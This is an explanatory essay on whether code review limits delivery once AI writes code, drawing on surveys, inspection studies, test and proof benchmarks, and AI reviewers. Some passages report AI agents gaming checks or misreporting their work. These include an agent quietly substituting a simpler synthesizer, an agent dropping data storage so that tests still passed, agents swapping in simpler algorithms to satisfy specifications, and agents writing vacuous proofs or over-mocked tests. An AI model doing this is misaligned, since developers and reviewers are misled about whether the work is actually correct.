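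In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1 percent of firms have adopted AI reviewers, apparently without easing the bottleneck in delivery. This is only weak evidence that slow review isn't the whole problem, because people still do most of the reviewing at those firms. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also found no support for the idea that using AI for review eliminates reviewers' difficulties with volume, though the reviewers under most pressure may be the most likely to turn to AI.

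### Other places where the limit could be

**Deciding what to build.** Andrew Ng calls product management the new bottleneck in slides for a Stanford course. Once a prototype takes hours to build, the slow part is getting feedback and choosing what to do next. He adds that teams are moving toward fewer engineers per product manager, in some cases one to one. App store data offer some support. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months in any of the four marketplaces they examined. People may not want the new apps, or may not have found them. In either case, faster review would mostly have increased the number of new apps without increasing their total use.

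This account overlaps with the review account. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive, and that "that gate is gone". The online shop's reviewer may now receive a working discount feature before anyone has decided whether the shop wants it. Her queue would then include product decisions that look like code reviews, and adding reviewers wouldn't settle them.

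In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, so a firm can't fix a shortage just by hiring. In the LeadDev survey, only 18 percent said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider architecture. If too few people understand the system, that will slow planning and repairs as well as review.

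**Testing and integration.** CircleCI can observe this stage directly because its service automatically builds and tests code. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, an article in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Since the first quarter, daily activity had risen by 40 percent on feature branches, the separate copies of the code where developers work on unfinished changes, and by 17 percent on the main branch, where finished changes go. Over the same period, tests on the main branch passed more often, runs finished faster, and teams repaired broken builds sooner. If automated testing were the main limit, these improvements should have let more work reach the main branch.

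CircleCI's explanation is that teams start more work than they finish. But it sells testing services, its data cover only its customers, and test runs don't show how long a person took to approve a change. An agent that pushes ten attempts at one change produces more branch activity than a developer who pushes two, so part of the 40 percent may be retries. The figures also don't rule out manual testing or coordination between teams as the limit.

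Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time AI saves them on more testing or on cleaning up old code, neither of which counts as a new feature. It also suggests that cautious firms use AI for minor bugs and maintenance, where even a large gain does little for the business. In both cases, output per engineer could look flat even without a bottleneck.

Of these explanations, a shortage of understanding seems the hardest to separate from a shortage of review, and it fits the figures on who reviews what. A shortage of decisions about what to work on fits the app stores better than it fits Chen and Stratton's firms, where tasks are already in a tracker and somebody has presumably chosen to do them.

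### An experiment that would separate them

All of these studies observe what happened after people adopted AI, and none of them sped up review and measured the effect on output. A large company could test this by randomly assigning extra help to teams for six months. One group would get 20 hours a week from reviewers who already know the code, and another would get the same hours from a product manager. A third would get a test and integration engineer, and a fourth would spend the hours teaching its own members the parts of the system they don't know. A comparison group would get the same hours from an ordinary developer, since extra labor of any kind might help a little.

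The company would then measure finished tasks, adjusted for size, as well as escaped defects and customers' use of new features. It would also need to plant known errors in some changes, and remove them before release, to check that faster review hadn't raised the share of errors missed. If review is the limit, the first group should release clearly more working software than the others. If decisions are the limit, the first group would have shorter queues but deliver few additional features that customers use, while the second would deliver more. Some teams should get two kinds of help at once, because testing may become the next constraint once review is faster.

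Rigby and colleagues' randomized trial at Meta shows that experiments on review are practical, but they reported time in review, not software released. Output is harder to measure. Even with 655 firms, Chen and Stratton could barely distinguish a 13.7 percent rise from zero, so a trial of output would probably need hundreds of teams.

Reviewers' vacations provide an easier but less precise test of whether review limits delivery. When the only person who can approve payment code is away for three weeks, changes to that code will stall. If the team has caught up by the end of the quarter, her absence only delayed the work. If the team finishes fewer payment features that year than similar teams whose reviewers stayed, review was limiting what it could deliver.

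## How much code people can check, and how well

The oldest careful measurements of how fast people can check code come from IBM in 1976. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* describes a formal procedure in which about four people study the same code separately and then meet. One of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code aloud while the group looks for errors. They don't discuss alternative designs or look for fixes.

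Fagan's guide rates for inspecting operating-system code were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. A team at the insurer Aetna inspected business software faster, at 709 lines an hour for preparation and 539 for the meeting. With four people at every step, these rates work out to about 17 lines per person-hour for the system code and 77 for the business code, not counting repairs.

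At those rates, a change of 24 lines, the median at Google, would take 19 to 84 person-minutes to review. Google's developers spent three hours a week reviewing about four changes, or roughly 45 minutes on each, which is within that range. But a 1,000-line change from an agent would take 13 to 59 person-hours, and few teams will spend that long. Fagan also limited meetings to two hours each and two a day, because most teams found fewer errors after that.

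### Reading speed, change size and defects found

At Aetna, design and code inspections found 82 percent of all the errors found in a 4,439-line program through its first six months of use. Unit tests (tests of individual parts) found the rest. These figures cover one program by two programmers and exclude errors that nobody noticed. In 2008 research cited by LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026), Capers Jones reported a lower share for formal inspections, 60 to 65 percent of latent defects, compared with about 30 percent for most forms of testing.

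Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that slower review removed more defects. They analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had recorded their work in detail, and controlled for differences such as the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in the code. These developers were checking their own programs, so a colleague might do better or worse. Even careful readers in these studies missed somewhere between a fifth and a half of the known defects.

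The common advice to keep changes under 200 to 400 lines comes from a study of 2,500 reviews, run by a company that sells a review tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. According to a summary on mikeconley.ca, the researchers didn't fully trust the logged defect counts, so they read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted any edit the review prompted as a defect, which would include a better variable name.

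The same blog suggests that reviewers' limited time could explain the decline. Suppose a reviewer finds five defects an hour and stops after an hour, regardless of the change's size. She finds 50 defects per thousand lines in a 100-line change but only 10 per thousand in a 500-line change, even if both have the same defect rate. The large change still ships with more defects, so the warning still applies. But if time fully explains the decline, reviewing the large change in five one-hour sittings would work as well as splitting it into five smaller changes.

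These rates apply only roughly to today's reviews. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, note that few companies adopted formal inspection because of the time and cost. The reviews that replaced it usually have one reviewer and no meeting. Most of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified weren't about defects, so part of those 45 minutes at Google presumably wasn't spent looking for them. Compilers and static analysis also now catch many errors that Fagan's teams had to find by eye, and the rest may be harder to spot. Fagan's rates are therefore more useful for checking claims about capacity than for scheduling reviews. For example, someone who approves a 1,000-line change in ten minutes has read it at 6,000 lines an hour, 30 times the speed at which Kemerer and Paulk's reviewers still missed up to half of the defects.

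### What reviewers say has become harder

Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, choosing most of them for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing. Fifty-six percent said keeping up had become harder since AI began to write code, while 22 percent said it had become easier. The table shows how often respondents met particular problems and how that had changed.

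| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
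| The author couldn't explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of code changes have improved, perhaps because agents write one for every change, but authors understand their own changes less well than they used to. One interviewee used to review code less closely if it came from a colleague whose code usually worked. They now check every change as closely as they would an intern's, because they can't tell how much of it the colleague has read. Another said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

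The interviews were more negative than the survey. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who passed review comments straight to an agent, while survey respondents said that repeated mistakes and badly handled comments had become less common. The difference in review load between the two groups may explain this. If so, averages understate the strain on the few people who do most of the reviewing. Only about 9 percent of the people invited to take the survey responded, so the respondents may also not be typical.

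Respondents also named the two most helpful measures their teams had taken. Twenty-seven percent chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26 percent chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the codebase came third, with 19 percent. These rankings partly reflect how common each measure is. Only 10 percent chose training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but only 12 percent had used them or seen them used. Most people with experience of them may have rated them highly, or they may have had few other measures to choose from. Asked about their own attention, 57 percent said they were more selective about what they read within a change, and they rated this about as helpful as allocating more time. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any of these steps reduced missed defects.

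### Why AI review did not go with an easier workload

Eighty-two percent of respondents had used AI for review themselves. Newman and colleagues found that respondents who had used it, or who saw more AI comments on the changes they reviewed, had no less difficulty keeping up. Those who had used AI reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

AI review can help even when the reviewers who use it report more difficulty than those who don't. For example, one reviewer might get 10 changes a week and read them unaided, while another gets 40 and turns to AI because she can't keep up. If the AI saves her a quarter of her review time, she still has the workload of 30 unaided reviews and reports more difficulty than her colleague. One interviewee described building a review agent in a similar situation, after realizing that reviews could take up eight hours a day.

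The comparison was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit, because it had almost no group without exposure to AI review. Ninety-three percent of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they reviewed, and only 1 percent had no experience of AI review. A reviewer who saves time may also use it to read more carefully, which could reduce missed defects without reducing her workload. Seventy-eight percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had improved the speed, though developers have badly misjudged their own speed before. The correlation is still some evidence that adopting AI review is not enough by itself to relieve reviewers. To measure how much it helps, a company would have to assign it to some teams and withhold it from others.

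### How many agent-written changes people look at

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61 percent had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23 percent, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent.

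"No recorded review" means nobody left a comment. A maintainer may have read every line and approved the change without commenting, and Duma and colleagues could not distinguish this from a change that nobody opened. The developer who ran the agent may also have checked the code before submitting it. Some of these pull requests may have been abandoned drafts that needed no review. So the 61 percent is an upper limit on the share that nobody checked, and the true figure could be much lower.

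But the 16 percent may overstate how much people checked. Over a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. Duma and colleagues also count a bare "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in 30 percent of the agent-written changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones. Low human participation therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code. However, among reviewed changes, people working without AI reviewers handled 25 percent of the human-written ones but only 8 percent of the agent-written ones.

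### Whether reviewers are stricter with AI-written code

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions twice, once about code changes written by people and once about changes written mainly by AI. Sixty-five percent said they trusted the AI-written changes less at the outset.

Respondents reported using different kinds of check on AI-written code, but not more kinds. When verifying difficult logic, 65 percent run or inspect the tests for AI-written changes, compared with 52 percent for human-written ones, and 21 percent rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with 11 percent. Yet fewer accepted tests as enough to approve an AI-written change (24 percent, compared with 41), and more wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves (55 percent, compared with 29). These findings are compatible because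 tests can help a reviewer investigate a change and still miss the case that matters, as the shop's tests did at exactly $100. When some doubt remained and time had run out, 44 percent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one.

The survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) had similar results. Reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it, even when the change had passed its automated tests. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second and was worded a little differently, so these numbers probably exaggerate the effect.

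Both surveys ask people to compare human and AI authors, which encourages them to report a difference. Experiments give less reason to expect one. Rahman and colleagues describe a trial in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more wrong revisions. Reviewers also may not know who wrote the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognize machine-written code.

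Reviewers' behavior over time also fits poorly with what they say. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30 to 37 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone.

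Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But the two trends would go together even if reviewers read as closely as ever, since someone who approves a change usually has less to say about it than someone who wants it fixed. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this explanation out.

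### Overreliance as a response to the cost of checking

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. In code review, it is a false acceptance caused by the reviewer trusting the AI instead of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is largely a choice, whereas many researchers have treated it as a bias that people can hardly avoid. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and skip the check if the gain is too small.

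They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, published in 2023. Each participant had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, which ran through a wall when the answer was wrong.

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones, because medium mazes took more work to solve themselves. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns. It saved the most effort there, since spotting a line through a wall is much quicker than solving a big maze. Explanations that were harder to follow, such as a written list of turns, helped less. Overreliance also fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues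 offered more money for correct answers.

For a code reviewer, the choice might look like this. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, d the chance that she catches the defect if she checks, L what a missed defect costs her, and c what checking costs her. Checking pays for her only if

p × d × L > c

The online shop's reviewer spends 48 minutes on each change. One change in ten is wrong, and she catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, so she spends 10 hours checking for each defect she catches (0.8 hours / 0.08 defects). Checking is worth her while if a missed defect would lose her more time than that. If agents improve until only one change in 50 is wrong, the threshold rises to 50 hours. She will then have good reason to skim, because most of the harm from a missed defect falls on others.

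Two remedies follow from the inequality. The shop could hold her responsible for defects she misses, but this would also give her a reason to block sound changes. Or it could make checking easier by giving her evidence that works like the highlighted route. A test that places an order of exactly $100 and displays the total takes seconds to judge. An agent's three-paragraph account of its reasoning is more like the written list of turns, because she has to compare each sentence with the code.

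An AI's work is harder to check in code than in a maze. Anyone can see a line cross a wall, and the simulated AI always showed its real route, whereas a coding agent may give a convincing explanation for wrong code. The maze participants were also paid volunteers on a website, with no colleagues waiting for an answer. The general result, that people check more when checking is easy and errors matter to them, probably still applies to code. In the *Level Up!* survey, 46 percent of respondents who answered the question worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. Overreliance was the only major problem with AI review for which Newman and colleagues found no helpful strategy.

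### Whether reviewers lose skill when they stop writing code

Reviewing may also get worse because developers stop building things themselves. LeadDev argues that they then slowly lose the judgment they need to catch an AI's mistakes. One of its examples comes from Sam Aaron, who develops music software. An AI agent told to run an existing synthesizer inside a web browser quietly substituted a simpler one of its own. The demo made a sound, and only close examination showed that it was the wrong program. Aaron attributes the ability to work with such tools to many years of development experience.

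This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it directly, and it is easy to confuse with fatigue or with unfamiliarity with a particular system. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people who review all day get tired and start "stamping" everything. Rest or shorter shifts should fix that within days, while a lost skill would take longer to recover. Fong-Jones also worries about code that "zero people" understand, not even its author or reviewer. Even an excellent programmer would have trouble understanding the code if they had just joined the company.

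On the other hand, a developer who reviews code for ten hours a week gets far more practice at reading it than one who reviews for three, and finding defects in someone else's code is a different task from writing code. Survey respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase. But 62 percent said review felt less like mentoring than before, and half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to code. Experienced reviewers may therefore keep their skill for years while newer ones never acquire it. Only 8 percent of respondents had begun reviewing after AI started writing code, too few to show whether this is happening.

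A company could test whether developers get worse at reviewing code when they stop writing it. It would first give them a set of changes with planted defects to review, then ask a randomly chosen half to write some of their code by hand for a year while the rest only direct agents and review. At the end, both groups would review a new set. If the second group finds fewer defects, and the gap remains after a week's rest and on code that neither group has seen before, the second group has lost skill.

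## What tests, proofs and AI reviewers catch and miss

Automated checks are just as thorough when the review queue is long, so they are the obvious way to cover code that people have no time to read. The defects each kind of check misses depend largely on what it compares the code with. A test compares the code's result with the answer the test's author expected for one input, and a proof compares the code with a formal statement about all inputs. An AI reviewer usually has nothing so definite and has to infer what the change ought to do from the code and its description.

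### How a wrong change passes its tests

Researchers who study automated repair call a patch (a change meant to fix a bug) "plausible" if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies of the gap between plausible and correct patches. Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A coding agent gets the issue and the codebase, and its patch counts as a success if it passes the tests that came with the developers' fix.

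Those developers only needed to check one fix, not to tell every right fix from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program in a new way, through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Their test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 agent patches that left out the conversion passed. Those patches would fail for a user whose settings give the password as the number 12345.

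Yu, Cao and colleagues had a language model write extra tests for each issue, including some aimed at nearby lines that no test had run. These tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 198 of the 500 tasks. The model then wrote deliberately wrong versions of the developers' fix that still passed the tests, and new tests to catch them, which raised the number of tasks to 251. Targeting untested lines accounted for only eight of those tasks, which fits the earlier point that test coverage doesn't measure correctness.

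Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent under the stronger tests. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

The 19.8 percent is the share of passing patches that were wrong, not the miss rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. The top agent's scores give a rough estimate of the miss rate. The agent failed 37.8 percent of all tasks under the stricter standard, including 16.6 percent of all tasks that it had passed under the original tests. The original tests therefore missed about 44 percent of its failures, assuming that every patch they rejected was wrong.

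The new tests can also be too strict. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their tests for 53 tasks required some incidental detail of the developers' fix, and they revised or removed those tests. Leaving out these tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2 percent. Yu, Cao and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false rejection rate of 10.6 percent, but Wu and colleagues note that this figure measures how many tasks had bad tests, not how many correct patches were rejected. The number of correct patches among the 2,184 is therefore uncertain.

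A separate audit, PatchDiff, suggests that number would be hard to establish. According to Wu and colleagues, it examined 877 passing patches from three systems. Running the rest of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing each patch with the developers' fix on generated inputs turned up suspicious differences in 260. People examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because nobody had specified what the program should do in those cases.

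Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the tests or interprets their results. In another audit, correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the verdict on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches. In an older study of repairs to the programming language PHP, the test setup used the patched PHP interpreter to help decide whether its own tests passed.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

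Code changes at work rarely come with a hidden set of tests. The agent that wrote the code often writes the tests too, so they can repeat its misreading of the request, as with the discount at exactly $100.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which an agent revised its patches using tests generated from the issue. Before revision, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed the generated tests, but 50 of them failed tests that the researchers had held back. After revision, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but only eight more passed both sets. With GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and nine. Revision helped a little, but most of the gain was on the generated tests alone.

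Those models are old, but newer agents have the same problem. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature over several stages, only 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. A harder stage could make a run fail both sets of tests, so *FeatureArc* also compares runs at the same stage of the same task. In that comparison, the agents' own tests hardly helped predict the hidden results. Runs whose own tests passed at the end passed the hidden tests 52.9 percent of the time, against 47.9 percent for runs whose own tests failed.

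*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures both kinds of error in tests, rejecting correct code and accepting wrong code. Four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and the suites ran against correct code written by a person and against wrong code for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct code | Suites that failed the wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
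| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Adding the two columns together gives 69 percent for Fable 5's suites and 81 percent for GPT-5.6's, while random verdicts would average 100 percent. We would expect totals below 100 if the models repeated their misunderstandings in their tests, because a model that misreads a request will write tests that pass code with the same misreading and fail correct code. But the estimates for wrong code are very imprecise, since they rest on only seven to 20 repositories per model. Some suites may also have failed the human's code because it used a different name or error message where the specification allowed either.

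Agents' tests can also check less than they appear to. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analyzed over 1.2 million commits and found that agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A test that replaces the shop's payment service with a mock can show that the checkout calls the service, but not that the service accepts the call. Bhati cites a study in which many agent-written tests mainly displayed what the program did instead of checking whether it was correct. Asking agents for more tests did not significantly change whether they solved the task.

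Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The modified database passed every test, presumably because none of them checked whether data was stored.

Fuzzing doesn't need expected answers. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, which are almost always wrong whatever the program is for. But this misses bugs that don't cause a crash, such as a checkout applying the wrong discount. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such bugs as violations of a program's implicit rules, which rarely set off automated detectors. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

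### Proving a small function correct

Even a million test inputs leave others untried. Formal verification aims to cover them all by proving that the code meets a specification. Consider a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification has two conditions:

1. The result is at least as large as every number in the list.
2. The result is one of the numbers in the list.

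The code stores the first number, then goes through the rest and replaces the stored number whenever it reaches a larger one. The proof shows that after the code has read k numbers, the stored number is the largest of those k. This is true for k = 1, when the code has read only the first number. If it is true after k numbers, it is also true after k + 1, because the code keeps the larger of the stored number and the new one. It is therefore true at the end of the list, whatever the list contains, and both conditions follow.

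A proof checker confirms each step mechanically. In the language Dafny, the programmer writes the conditions beside the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, a person or an AI supplies the steps. *AlgoVeri* (2026) illustrates both approaches with a function that searches a list. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that proofs suit language models well because the checker rejects an invented step and the model can try again.

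A proof shows only that the code meets the stated conditions. Without the second condition, a function that returned the largest number plus one would also pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a specification named "MaxCorrect" requires only that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 meets that requirement, so Dafny accepts the proof, even though the function returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

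Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced another team's method for writing Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of 164 short problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs contained no statement about their result for Dafny to prove, and only 1.9 percent tied their proof to a separately defined specification. For most of the accepted programs, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. The example in the method's prompt also lacked a statement about its result, so the finding is better evidence that "verified" is used loosely than it is of the model's ability.

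The paper's own system requires a link to the specification, yet 11.5 percent of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

For the online shop, a specification might require the checkout to charge 90 percent of any subtotal above $100 and the full price otherwise. A proof that the code meets this specification would permanently rule out the error at exactly $100, along with errors at every other subtotal. It wouldn't reveal the gift-card hole, because the code would still meet the specification. The reviewer could stop reading the code for this rule, but she would have to read the specification and think about what it leaves out. This saves a lot of work when the specification is much shorter than the code, as it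 often is for sorting or compression, but for a dozen lines of discount logic the two are about the same length.

### How far AI-written proofs had got by 2026

According to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. The central theorem (de Moura 2026, *Lean*) is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original, at every compression level. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but it doesn't establish that files get smaller, because two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

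Outside testers used a fuzzer and Claude on lean-zip and found two bugs, both outside what its proofs covered (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). One allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which a malicious input makes the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs. The proofs rely on that software being correct. The testers had great difficulty finding any other bugs.

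In October 2026, formal verification of existing software reached a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). A Russian-language article, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. No person could read proofs that long, but nobody needs to, because a proof checker verifies them. While attempting the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

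These proofs mostly establish that programs don't crash or misuse memory, not that they compute the right answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the computer and operating system. Claude could reuse existing fuzzing tests as specifications because "doesn't crash" means much the same for every library. Specifying correct behavior takes more work. Claude proved that zlib in the Linux kernel matches the published standard for the format, but most business software has no such standard.

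Cryptography has precise standards. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write and prove whole programs when people supply the specifications. Its benchmark has 43 repositories with 2,705 specifications. In August 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27 repositories within the 90-minute limit, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 percent of all specifications, but nine of the 16 repositories it left unfinished had more than ten specifications unproved, and on the hardest repositories it proved none. The missing proofs typically depended on the same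 few facts about the whole program, which the agent never found. Stronger models have come out since.

In some cases an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one, which met every specification because none mentioned speed. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and this exposed errors that the benchmark's human reviewers had missed. Machines can therefore help check specifications for contradictions, but they can't check whether a specification describes what people want.

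Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modeling. Their company sells verification services, but the evidence supports their conclusion. They also report that formalizing software can expose bugs even if the proof is never finished. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize part of the company's own software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs.

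The proof checker can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that affected the soundness of Lean, and recommends additional tests before anyone trusts an AI-written Lean proof. Checker bugs seem a much smaller risk than poor specifications, since one repair to the checker benefits every proof, while each new program needs its own specification. Most AI-written software has no proofs at all. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was formally verifying.

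### AI reviewers in everyday use

An AI reviewer can raise problems that no test or specification mentions, but it can also be wrong about them. In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that criticized code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes it as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. The paper also describes CriticGPT's successor, a version of the coding agent Codex trained for review, which can search the whole codebase and run code.

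Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to get higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to post findings with a high expected value:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the probability that the finding is correct, S is the loss it prevents if so, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the further loss from a false alarm. Suppose a minor bug would waste an hour of the shop's time, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. Posting is worthwhile only if the finding has more than a one in three chance of being correct. For a gift-card hole that would waste 50 hours, even a 5 percent chance is enough. Under the formula, doubtful findings are worth posting when the issue is serious but not when it is minor, so a single precision target for all comments would get one of these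 cases wrong.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. If people spent about 45 minutes on each, as Google's developers used to, the work would take over 9,000 of them full time. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. It commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46 percent of those comments led to edits, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written changes.

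Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a different design, in which up to seven specialized reviewers check areas such as security, performance and documentation, and a coordinating model removes duplicate and doubtful findings. In 30 days the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes. The median review took under four minutes. Reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $3.25 per change, because developers revise their code and have it reviewed again.

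Cloudflare also favors precision. The reviewers have instructions on what to ignore, and a change with one warning and no other serious findings still gets approved. The system produced about 1.2 findings per review, though the count probably includes some problems more than once, because later reviews repeat unfixed findings. Engineers overrode the system on 0.6 percent of changes, which could mean that its objections were usually sound or that it seldom blocked anything. Cloudflare gives no figure for precision, recall or escaped defects, but says the reviewers struggle with the reasons behind a design, effects on other systems, and errors that depend on the timing of events.

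Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results in a broader study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*. They followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects from before AI review, through early language-model reviewers, to agents. In projects that adopted agents quickly, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand changed lines. Projects that had relied heavily on the early reviewers saw no significant change. The researchers found no accompanying gain in quality, and most forms of review that involved AI did worse than review by people alone.

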